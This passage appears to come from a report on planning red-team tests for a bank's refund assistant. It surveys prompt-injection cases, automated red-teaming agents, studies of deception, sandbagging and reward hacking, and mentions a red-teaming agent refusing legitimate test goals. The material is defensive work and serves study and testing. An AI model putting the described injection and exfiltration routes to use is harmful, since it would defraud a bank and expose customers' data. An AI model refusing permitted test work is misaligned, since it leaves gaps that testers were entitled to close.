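Ravia accepts that EchoLeak fits existing classes but says they are too broad. He places it in three of the ten categories on a widely used OWASP list and considers prompt injection the best fit. He compares that label to "buffer overflow", an old name for attacks in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Programmers made progress once they identified a narrower kind, the stack overflow, because they could then build a specific check to detect it. Ravia proposes a similarly narrow class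 for AI, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. His company sells protection against such attacks, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

People can also disagree about how to classify an attack. Reddy and Gujral assign the steps of the same attack to five categories in OWASP's 2023 list, and also match them to ordinary web flaws and standard government security controls. If the bank marks "prompt injection" as tested, it could have sent 50 stock prompts to the chat window or planted instructions everywhere an outsider can write. The Dialogflow flaw falls outside the trifecta. Cloud security specialists would immediately recognise it as a case of excessive permissions, but a bank that searched only for AI flaws might never look for it.

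Knowing the class of attack is more useful for repairs than knowing a single prompt, because removing any one of the three ingredients stops every attack that depends on it. But removing an ingredient can be hard. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce restricted the web addresses its agents could use. The flaws that Poireault reports a year later let attackers send data out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A list of approved links may not control DNS traffic.

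The bank could use the trifecta to search its own assistant for flaws. Suppose outsiders can write to the assistant in two ways, as customers and as merchants. The assistant has access to three kinds of private data: balances, past transactions and contact details. Data could leave in three ways: through links in a reply, images that the app loads automatically, or notes attached to refunds. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations to examine. If the engineers stop the app from loading outside images, they remove six of these without running any attacks. The trifecta provides the three categories, but the engineers have to work out what belongs in each, and if they forget that refunds carry notes, they will leave another six combinations untested.

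## Whether AI agents can write the custom tests

The bank needed engineers who knew the product to list those 18 combinations, and someone would still have to write attacks for each one. Several companies and research groups have built AI agents to do part of this work. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses or writes attacks, runs them, scores the results and tries again. If an agent could do everything a hired team does, the bank could have a custom test for little more than the cost of computing.

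### From a stated goal to a finished test

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent of this kind. All three work at Dreadnode, a security company that offers the agent through its platform. The agent can use more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt (such as translating it or adding a role-play) and 130 scorers. With PyRIT or garak, the operator has to know which components suit the target and how to combine them.

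An operator might ask the agent to find out whether a model will write malware. The agent writes a program that connects that model to an attacking model and a judge model, then runs the program and reports the results. If the model resists single messages, the operator can ask the agent to try a longer conversation with it, without explaining the goal again. An operator who doesn't know which attack to use can ask the agent to recommend one.

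Most of the attack methods in the catalogue were already public. The agent mainly automates the engineering work of choosing them, connecting them to a target and rerunning them with changes.

### What 674 attacks on Llama Scout found

Dheekonda and colleagues tried the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. They used 68 goals, such as producing ransomware or a biased job advertisement. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 tries, and the operator wrote no code. They reported a success rate of 85%.

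That rate depends on a generous definition of success. The system recorded a finding whenever the judge scored a reply at 0.3 or more out of 1, and 573 of the 674 attacks reached that score. But in the same results, only 401 attacks (59.5%) are labeled as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, and the other 253 are labeled as refusals. The findings outnumber the jailbreaks and partial successes by 152, which is also the number of findings rated "low" severity, so those may all have been refusals that the judge scored at 0.3 or more. One model, Kimi K2, was also both attacker and judge, so a blind spot could have affected both the attacks and the scores.

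The more important limit for the bank is that the test, though the agent assembled it quickly, was generic. Its goals came from Dreadnode's ready-made datasets, and its target was a bare model without any company's data, tools or rules.

In their paper's subtitle, Dheekonda and colleagues claim to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but they did not time people doing the same job. They estimate that a full assessment with the agent would take days, because the three-hour run used only three attack methods and five prompt settings. They also haven't compared the agent's choices with those of experts.

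In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that the model running the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because it interprets the goal as harmful. This happens with sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons, so the agent could leave gaps in some of the areas where testing matters most. The bank might have the same problem if the model mistook a refund-fraud test for an attempted fraud.

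Dheekonda also said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, new combinations of flaws, and systems with little history of attacks. EchoLeak, which took a team about three months to piece together, needed several of these strengths. His admission is fairly credible because he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the agent's limits, but it rests on his experience, not on a measured comparison.

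### An automated search against three experts

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared automated red-teaming with red-teaming by people. The program searched for flaws in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. It began with a curated set of example prompts, used a language model to write and alter new ones, and kept those that scored well or added variety.

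The search covered six kinds of failure: deception, deliberate underperformance, misuse of tools, disclosure of private data, misleading reasoning, and "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies a scoring rule without doing the task properly. To stop the program from finding the same kind of failure repeatedly, Wei and colleagues required a minimum level of coverage:

C = (1/6) · Σⱼ 1[ maxₚ Vⱼ(p) > τⱼ ]

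Vⱼ(p) is the score of prompt p for failure type j, and τⱼ is the threshold for counting a failure. C is the share of the six failure types for which at least one prompt passed the threshold. The program had to reach a C of 0.8, so it needed at least five of the six types.

It found 47 flaws that experts confirmed, 21 of them high-severity. With the same query limit, an existing automated attack called AdvPrompter found 23, templates from public benchmarks found 18, and three AI safety experts found 12. Wei and colleagues claim a 3.9-fold advantage over manual testing, which is 47 divided by 12.

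The human baseline is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues write that the three experts followed a structured protocol, but they don't report how long the experts worked, how much experience they had or who selected them. They also don't report whether the people who confirmed the flaws knew which method had found each one. They define the discovery rate as flaws per unit of time, but 3.9 is the ratio of the total numbers of flaws. That equals the ratio of the discovery rates only if the experts and the program took equally long.

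The experts also found fewer flaws than the public templates exposed. If the result is sound, the bank would have learned more about this model from the templates than from these three people. But the experts may have had too little time, or counting flaws may favour methods that find many simple ones. Twelve flaws found by three people can't show what a good professional team would find in a deployed product.

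Giving both sides the same number of queries doesn't account for the higher cost of expert time. Wei and colleagues put the program's computing cost at about $12.50 per flaw, or nearly $590 for all 47. That would pay for only a few hours of a specialist's time, so equal budgets might have widened the gap. However, the $12.50 doesn't include the labour of the experts who checked the program's findings.

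Some of the flaws would also matter little to a bank. In one example of data disclosure, the model invented realistic personal details for people who may not exist. Those details could help a fraudster write a convincing message, but they don't expose any customer's account.

The most useful result for designing a custom test is that the range of flaws the program found depended on a list of failures that people had written. When Wei and colleagues removed the coverage requirement, the program still found 44 flaws, but in only two of the six categories. Allowing it 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000 added only two flaws, so a longer run would not have made up for a missing category.

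### People who wrote scripts and people who typed

A much larger comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, Dreadnode's public site for practising attacks on AI models. In each challenge, players have to extract a hidden secret. The site verifies the secret automatically, so the results don't depend on a language-model judge.

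Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts, and 47.6% of the time when they did everything by hand. Attempts counted as automated if the pattern of messages suggested a script. People still decided what the script should try, so the study doesn't compare people with AI agents.

Users also chose their own method, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People who can write a script may be more skilled, which would make automation look better than it is. But Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate an easy challenge, so the scripts faced harder ones. How the researchers identified scripts may also have favoured automation. Their initial rules labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three messages counted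 as a manual failure.

Persistence probably explains much of automation's advantage. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8.0. In a challenge where a chatbot guarded a database, one script failed 613 times before its next request revealed the hidden table. In another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. Successful users took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, although the easier challenges again skew the comparison in favour of manual users.

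Users who combined the two methods had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for those who only used scripts. Many of the users who combined methods may have turned to a script after failing by hand on challenges they found difficult, so the lower rate doesn't show that human involvement made the scripts worse.

AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark that Dheekonda and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on agents themselves. The best models solved up to 61% of its 70 challenges on their own. But each challenge gives the agent a goal and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. The bank would have to provide both for its own assistant.

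### Petri and developers' own testing

AI developers now use agents to test their own models. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source tool it launched in October 2025, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. UK AISI also uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. OpenAI automates its attacks with GPT-Red, which outperformed human participants on a copy of an earlier competition.

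Petri mainly tests for bad tendencies in the model, such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. A thief only needs to persuade the bank's model, which may be possible even if the model isn't deceptive. A good result in Petri would therefore be little evidence that the model resists refund fraud, unless someone wrote scenarios for it.

These scenarios start from "seed instructions", which tell the auditor what situation to create. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, and users can write their own. Anthropic says that testing a new idea about a model's behaviour takes only minutes of hands-on effort, but a person still has to come up with the idea.

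People have also had to help make the tests realistic, because models often notice signs that a situation is artificial. Anthropic's researchers collected real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases by hand and gave them to the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and further measures to keep models from recognising the test.

With version 3.0, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer would control it. The new version makes it easier to change the auditor and the target separately. It also has an add-on called Dish, which tests a coding agent with the instructions and software it uses in practice.

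Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the add-on works with three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The target sees its real tools, but the auditor intercepts requests to use most of them and supplies invented results. A tester can see whether the agent would attempt something dangerous without letting it do any damage. The test can't show whether the company's permissions would have stopped the action, or whether a real tool would have returned something unexpected. The bank could write a connection for its own assistant, but the simulation would lack set-up mistakes like ForcedLeak's expired domain.

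### How tools and access change the results

Testing a model that only writes text can also be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with tools. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) built an agent on Petri that runs three published conversational attacks and can delete failed messages from the target's memory. They tested it against Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, using 200 HarmBench requests.

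The agent's ability to delete failed parts of the conversation seemed to help. The X-Teaming attack succeeded 65% of the time with the original program and 76% with the agent. The agent succeeded on 47 requests where the original program had failed, and on 36 of those it had first gone back and deleted part of the conversation. The agent also had a higher success rate than PyRIT when running the Crescendo attack (91% versus 87.5%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

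Dou and Yang then gave the target simulated tools. Crescendo's success rate fell from 91% to 78%, and X-Teaming's fell from 76% to 55.5%. ActorAttack's rose from 51% to 56%, which may also be chance. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual persuasion that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on. The results show that an agent that picks its attacks from results on a model without tools could pick the wrong ones for the bank's assistant. The test measured only harmful compliance with HarmBench requests, so it doesn't show that tools made the model safer overall.

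The tester's level of access can also distort the results. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used free programs designed to improve prompts to search for harmful ones. A judge model rated the danger of each reply from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the programs rewrote the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. The bank's customers can't do that, so these figures don't estimate what a customer could achieve. If the bank tells an agent to attack its assistant, the bank also has to specify what the agent can change.

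### What people still have to supply

The table applies the six parts of a test to the agents in these studies.

| Part | What the agents did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Developed a stated goal into specific scenarios | The goals, categories or seed instructions |
| Attack | Chose, combined and revised attacks | The catalogue of methods and the starting examples |
| Target | Sent the attacks and sometimes simulated tools | Access, and a realistic copy where needed |
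| Judge | Scored replies against general criteria | The criteria, and a check of the findings |
| Tally | Counted results and rated severity | The cost of each outcome to the business |
| Decision | Nothing | Whether to release, repair or accept the risk |

An agent could probably do more than this for the bank. If it had the written refund policy, it might write a test that splits one claim into several, each under the $100 cap. But if the policy doesn't specify that the cap applies to the total refunded for a purchase, the agent could treat the split refunds as acceptable. Someone from the fraud department would know what the rule was for.

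The agent would also need test accounts for a customer and a merchant, a way to simulate several days passing, and access to the refund log. Wei and colleagues recommend testing models that have tools in an isolated environment, which the bank's engineers would have to build. This preparation could take much longer than the test, and the three hours in the Llama Scout study didn't include anything like it.

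Rating severity requires the same local knowledge. Dreadnode's system rates a finding by its general category and the judge's score, so it might give a wrongful refund of $5 the same rating as one of $5,000. Its operators can correct the ratings, but only after reading the findings. At one minute each, the 573 findings on Llama Scout would take more than nine hours to read, about three times as long as the agent took to produce them.

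### How to compare agents with experts fairly

None of these studies compared an agent with a professional team on the same deployed product. A useful trial would give both the same version of the bank's assistant, the same written policy and the same test accounts. It would also include experts who are allowed to use the agent, and a stock scan to show what custom testing adds.

The trial should include several independent attempts with each approach, compare typical teams with typical runs, and report how much each varies. The contest instead compared one search program, which broke 69% of scenarios, with a large crowd, which broke 100%.

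Each side should get the same amount of money, and the agent's budget should include the time spent preparing it and checking its findings. A second comparison could give each side the same number of days, which matters if the bank has a release date. If the agent refuses part of the job, any flaws it misses as a result should count against it.

Reviewers who don't know which side reported a flaw should confirm it using the refund log and other records. They should count flaws by cause, so 500 successful prompts that one repair would stop count as one flaw. The bank should then estimate the possible loss from each flaw.

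The overlap between the two sides would also give a rough estimate of what both had missed. If the agent finds a flaws, the experts find e, and b of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ a·e / b

For example, if the agent finds 20 flaws, the experts find 12, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 26, which leaves about 14 that neither has found. The formula assumes that the experts are no more likely to find a flaw the agent found than any other flaw. In practice, both would probably find the easy ones, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

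The engineers could check this by planting known flaws in the test copy, such as an expired domain on an approved list or a refund cap that resets each day, and measuring what share each side finds. Planted flaws reflect only what the engineers can imagine, and one product may have too few serious flaws for a small difference between the two sides to be meaningful. The trial would therefore have to cover several products before a bank could use the results to decide whether to hire a team or run an agent.

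## How to combine public tools with custom testing

Until someone runs such a trial, the bank has to divide its budget between free tools and paid testers without knowing exactly what each would find. Even so, it should run cheap, general tests before expensive, specific ones. A specialist who spends two days finding jailbreaks that a scanner would have found overnight has two fewer days to test the refund system. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) uses a similar order, in which testers try individual prompts before they attack the entire system.

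### The order of the work

The bank should start with public datasets because it has to choose a model before it has a product to test. It may not need to run them itself, because Gray Swan's tracker has free results on 17 benchmarks. One covers prompt injection, and 12 developed with NVIDIA cover business risks such as data protection. Gray Swan pays for these tests and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, which it needs because AI developers also hire it for private testing. The bank can't assume the most capable model is the safest, since CAISI found no consistent link between capability and robustness in Gray Swan's earlier competition. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", so the bank also has to check that a safe model can do the job.

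Once the assistant exists, the bank should run a scanner against every build, meaning every new version of the assistant's instructions, filters, tools or model, because any of these changes can reopen an old flaw. Results depend heavily on the scanner's settings. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several messages. The bank could run a short scan on each build and a longer one, with full conversations, every night.

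The bank should then derive custom scenarios from its own threat model. Without one, engineers tend to write scenarios for the attack they read about most recently. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* likewise describes studying the system and identifying threats before designing attacks.

A public list of risks can help testers notice what they have forgotten. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP based 75% of its latest ranking on practitioners' votes and 25% on data from 6,639 real incidents. Prompt injection came first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to companies' hard work to prevent it, but successful injections may also go unnoticed or unreported. The bank should use the list to check that its threat model is complete, but make its own estimate of how likely each attack is.

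Testers can adapt public scenarios instead of writing their own from scratch. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo before testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fixed bugs in its scenarios, connected it to Inspect and added their own malicious tasks. The bank could start with AgentDojo's simulated bank and substitute its own tools and rules.

Skilled testers should attack the assistant before launch, after the engineers have fixed what the scans and scenarios found. They can then look for combinations of weaknesses that nobody wrote a scenario for. Reports from outsiders come last because they require a live product. They are still needed because a few testers can't try everything that thousands of customers will, and the live system may differ from the copy the testers attacked.

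### A test plan for the bank's assistant

The table applies this order to the refund assistant. The limits are examples, and a real bank would set its own.

| Step | What the bank tests | What would stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | Published injection and jailbreak results for three candidates | Nothing yet, but the bank rejects a model that does far worse than the others |
| Scan every build | Known attacks through the chat window and merchants' messages | A known attack that moves money or reveals another customer's data |
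| Run custom scenarios | Refund rules, and every route by which private data could leave | Any refund outside the policy, or frequent refusals of valid refunds |
| Hire skilled testers | The complete system, including permissions and logs | A repeatable way to reach someone else's money or data |
| Invite outside reports | The live service | A confirmed route to theft, which would suspend refunds until the bank fixes it |

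The bank should compare models by their attack success rates after the same number of tries. A gap as wide as the one between Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 in Gray Swan's results would be enough to decide the choice, but if the gap is only one or two points, the bank could choose on price or quality instead.

The scan has to cover both routes of attack, so an engineer would have to write a short program that puts each injection into a merchant's message and then asks the assistant an innocent question about recent transactions. After each attack, the program checks the refund log as well as the reply. The launch has to wait if a role-play prompt gets an undeserved refund, but it can go ahead if the prompt only gets the assistant to swear, though the engineers should still fix that.

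For the custom scenarios, the bank already has its list of 18 combinations of entry points, private data and exits, which falls to 12 once the app stops loading outside images. It adds tests of the refund rules, such as a claim on day 90 and three $90 claims for one $270 purchase. It also needs harmless cases, such as a valid claim on day 30. Otherwise, the engineers could pass every attack test by making the assistant refuse nearly everyone.

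The hired testers should receive the refund policy, a list of the assistant's tools, test accounts for a customer and a merchant, and access to the logs. A real thief would have less access but may have months to work, while the testers have only a week or two. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, internal policies and models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections during testing. The bank could similarly let its testers turn off the reply filter in the test copy. If an attack works only with the filter off, the bank learns that the filter is its only protection against that attack.

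A clean result from the testers doesn't justify giving the assistant its full powers on the first day. The bank could launch with a refund limit of $20 and raise it to $100 after a month without problems. It should also build a switch that turns off only refunds, and test it before launch. Without the switch, a manager who receives a report of a flaw would have to either shut down the whole assistant or leave the flaw open.

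Outside researchers need clear rules about what they may attack. OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 is a good example. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), the bounty covered one product, ran from 28 April to 27 July and offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The bank could reward researchers for any refund they obtain that breaks its policy, provided that they use their own accounts and return the money.

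### From a finding to a permanent test

Suppose a tester gets two refunds for one purchase by requesting the first in the chat and triggering the second through a merchant's message. The engineers confirm both payments in the log and trace the problem to the refund tool, which checks each request separately and never adds them up.

Before a team repairs a flaw, it should save the attack that exposed the flaw as a regression test, which reruns an old failure to make sure it hasn't returned. The test contains the starting state of the accounts, the messages and the outcome that must not occur. Running the test on the unrepaired assistant checks that it detects the flaw. Otherwise, a pass after the repair may only mean that the test misses the flaw.

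Running an attack once per build is not enough to show that a repair worked. If the attack succeeded 20% of the time before the repair and the repair did nothing, a single run would miss it 80% of the time, while 14 runs would all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

The test should also include several rewordings of the attack, some of them hidden from the engineers making the repair, in case the model learns to refuse only the original wording. Repairing the refund tool's code avoids this problem, because code that adds up the refunds for each purchase will block the second payment no matter how the attacker asks for it.

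The bank has to keep the test private until the flaw is fixed, because the test contains working instructions for theft. If the flaw comes from the underlying model, the bank should send the details to the model's developer straight away, since only the developer can fix it. After the fix, the bank can share a general version of the test without its own account formats or internal rules. CAISI published its additions to AgentDojo for anyone to use, and Mozilla turns attacks from its bounty programme into probes for its free scanner. Other companies gain more from the bank's published test than the bank does, but the bank benefits when they publish theirs.

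Each finding can also improve the bank's monitoring. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's new red-teaming manual, explains that under the manual, every confirmed attack gets a detection rule and is added to the tests that run on each build. For the double refund, the rule could alert an employee whenever the total refunded for a purchase exceeds its price.

### Estimating what nobody has found

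The bank can use the overlap formula from the proposed trial to estimate how many flaws remain. In an invented example, the scanner finds 40 flaws in the assistant and the testers find 25, including ten that the scanner also found.

N ≈ 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The scanner found 40 flaws and the testers found 25, including 10 that the scanner also found. The scanner therefore found 40% of the flaws the testers did. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. Together, the scanner and the testers found 55 different flaws, so about 45 remain unfound.

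The estimate is too high if people find flaws that a scanner never could, because those flaws reduce the overlap and the formula gives a higher total when the overlap is lower.

Suppose the assistant has 68 flaws. Known prompts can trigger 48 of them, and the other 20 are in its permissions and business rules. The scanner finds 40 of the 48 prompt flaws and none of the other 20. The testers find 12 of the prompt flaws and 13 of the others. If the scanner is equally likely to find any prompt flaw, it will have found about ten of the testers' 12 (12 × 40/48). The counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives a total of 100, but the true total is 68 and only 13 flaws remain unfound.

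The bank can reduce this error by estimating the total for each kind of flaw separately. For the prompt flaws, 40 × 12 / 10 gives the correct total of 48. For flaws in permissions and business rules, the formula can't give an estimate because the scanner found none of them. The bank would need two testers to search for these independently and then compare their lists.

The testers also have to work without seeing the scanner's results, or the overlap will reflect what the bank told them. This conflicts with the aim of saving their time, so a reasonable compromise is to withhold the results for the first few days, count the overlap, and then hand over everything. The scan and the testers must attack the same version of the assistant. If the engineers have already fixed the flaws the scanner found, the testers can't find them again, and the overlap will be close to zero.

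Even then, the estimate is rough. An overlap of seven instead of ten would raise the estimated total from 100 to about 143, and an overlap of 13 would lower it to about 77. A high estimate is a reason to buy another week of testing, but a low one doesn't justify a launch, because one serious flaw can cost a lot of money and the estimate excludes flaws that neither method could find.

### How AI developers combine these methods

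The large AI developers also run several kinds of tests on each model and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model. Three cards from 2026 are useful examples, although each company chose its own tests and their percentages aren't comparable.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, new automated attacks, and jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's account of the preparations for Astra's release. Besides refusals, OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring. While preparing GPT-5.6, it used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many different harmful requests), then used those jailbreaks to improve the classifiers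 and monitoring.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on external red teaming for prompt injection and on attackers who adapt, and the latter includes a live bug bounty. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested both single messages and longer conversations. The model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app than with no system prompt. A company that buys access to the model has to write and test its own instructions.

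The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate of injections after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's shared test fell from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent samples of real attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, so the headline is too optimistic. The browser result also applies to Anthropic's own software, which has protections that the bank's assistant wouldn't have even if it used the same model.

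Government testers can find flaws that developers miss. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and its demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. Fast repair matters as much as discovery, so the bank should have engineers available during testing. Otherwise, it could be left with serious flaws and no time to fix them before launch.

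### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and to conduct and document adversarial tests, but this duty doesn't extend to the bank. Systemic risk here means a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely through the European market or society.

The EU's Code of Practice explains how providers can meet this duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says providers can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the law. Developers that sign it accept more specific commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable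 one or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include versions of the model with the fewest protections.

The safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) applies to providers of these models, "not AI systems". So a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model gets no test plan from the Code, and the developer's compliance doesn't show that the assistant is safe. Banking, consumer and data-protection rules may still impose duties on the bank. It can also ask the developer for test results, particularly for models that can use tools.

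In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on how to choose, run and report benchmarks. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective but considers them particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method for designing custom tests around an organisation's own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this framework with "one-size-fits-all tests".

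NIST (2025) also combined model testing, red teaming and field testing in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. It collected both experts' judgements and the impressions of people who tried the systems. The bank could add a field test cheaply by having employees use the assistant as ordinary customers would for a week before launch.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) has the most practical advice for a company with a product to test. It divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Scanners help most with exploitation. Persistence means checking whether an attack lasts beyond one conversation, for example by altering what an agent remembers. The manual is voluntary, but the bank can require a testing firm to follow the phases by writing them into the contract.

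OWASP also has criteria for choosing such a firm. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), good signs include new findings from custom tests, results that others can reproduce, and a person who checks every severe finding. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks that the firm presents as its own work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that cover only the model's written output. The bank could ask each firm for a sample report with the client's name removed. A report that lists only prompts and replies, with no tool calls or business losses, probably came from a scanner.

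### What the testing costs

The available figures give some idea of scale, but they measure different things, and none is the price of hiring a team to test one product.

| Work | Reported cost | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT scoring run | Less than $1 | A dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests |
| Wei and colleagues' automated search | About $590 in computing | 47 confirmed flaws in one model |
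| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | $25,000 | The first universal biological jailbreak |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan competition, 2025 | $171,800 in prizes | 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models |
| Gray Swan competition, 2026 | $300,000 in prizes | Prompt injections against AI agents |

Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in the 2025 competition made 1.8 million attempts to get models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. The prizes come to about $2.77 per successful attack, but many of those attacks must have exploited the same weaknesses, so the prize money per distinct weakness was higher. The figure also excludes the cost of building the test environments, running the models and checking the results.

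Kahn reports that four AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sponsored the prizes for the 2026 competition. A single bank is unlikely to spend that much on one assistant. However, Gray Swan invites some of its best competitors to work on private tests, so the public contests also help train people whom companies can later hire.

Free software also has labour costs, which for a complicated product will probably be much higher than computing costs. Mozilla offers companies a free assessment that takes a few minutes to set up, but it covers general categories such as jailbreaks and data extraction. Someone at the bank would still have to work out how those categories apply to refunds.

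A rough calculation can show how much a custom test is worth. Let p be the chance that a serious flaw remains after the free tests, d the chance that the testers would find it in time, and L the loss it would cause. The test is then worth about

p × d × L

If p is 20%, d is 50% and L is $500,000, the test is worth $50,000. Now suppose the bank stops all automatic refunds once they reach $10,000 in a day and can detect fraud within that day. L falls to $10,000, and the test is worth only $1,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out data theft, which a refund limit doesn't prevent. But it shows that limiting what the assistant can do may be a better use of money than searching for every way to misuse it.

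In its 2026 list, OWASP likewise tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when they do.

### When public tools are enough

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends rating each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. A bank's assistant that only gives branch opening hours rates low on all three, so the bank can reasonably use public results to choose a model, run a scanner, have an engineer read the successful attacks and then launch.

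This is reasonable only if the assistant is as limited as it looks. An engineer should confirm that it has no access to customer records and, given what happened with Dialogflow, that it doesn't share an environment or credentials with the refund assistant. This check takes an hour or two and doesn't require a specialist in language models.

Even a simple chatbot can do harm. OWASP's guide to choosing a testing firm puts customer chatbots and assistants that search internal documents in its "simple" category, but warns that they can leak data or give false answers that people trust. Promptfoo mentions the case of Air Canada, which was held liable for its chatbot's advice to a customer. The chatbot didn't need access to the payment system to give that advice. If the bank's assistant explains loan terms or responds to customers in distress, someone who knows those subjects should write tests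 for it, even if it can only produce text.

The bank should write custom scenarios if its assistant can access private data, reads text from outsiders or has a tool that changes something. If all three are true, the bank also needs skilled testers, unless it can remove one of them or put a person in charge of every important action. The same applies if a single mistake could cause serious injury or an irreversible loss, because the bank can't wait for outside reports to reveal such a flaw.

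The bank should repeat the rating whenever the assistant gains a new ability. For example, if the marketing department wanted the opening-hours assistant to book appointments, it would need to store names and phone numbers, write to the branch calendar and accept notes that an employee's AI assistant might later read. The assistant would probably still pass the old scan, because that scan didn't test any of these abilities.
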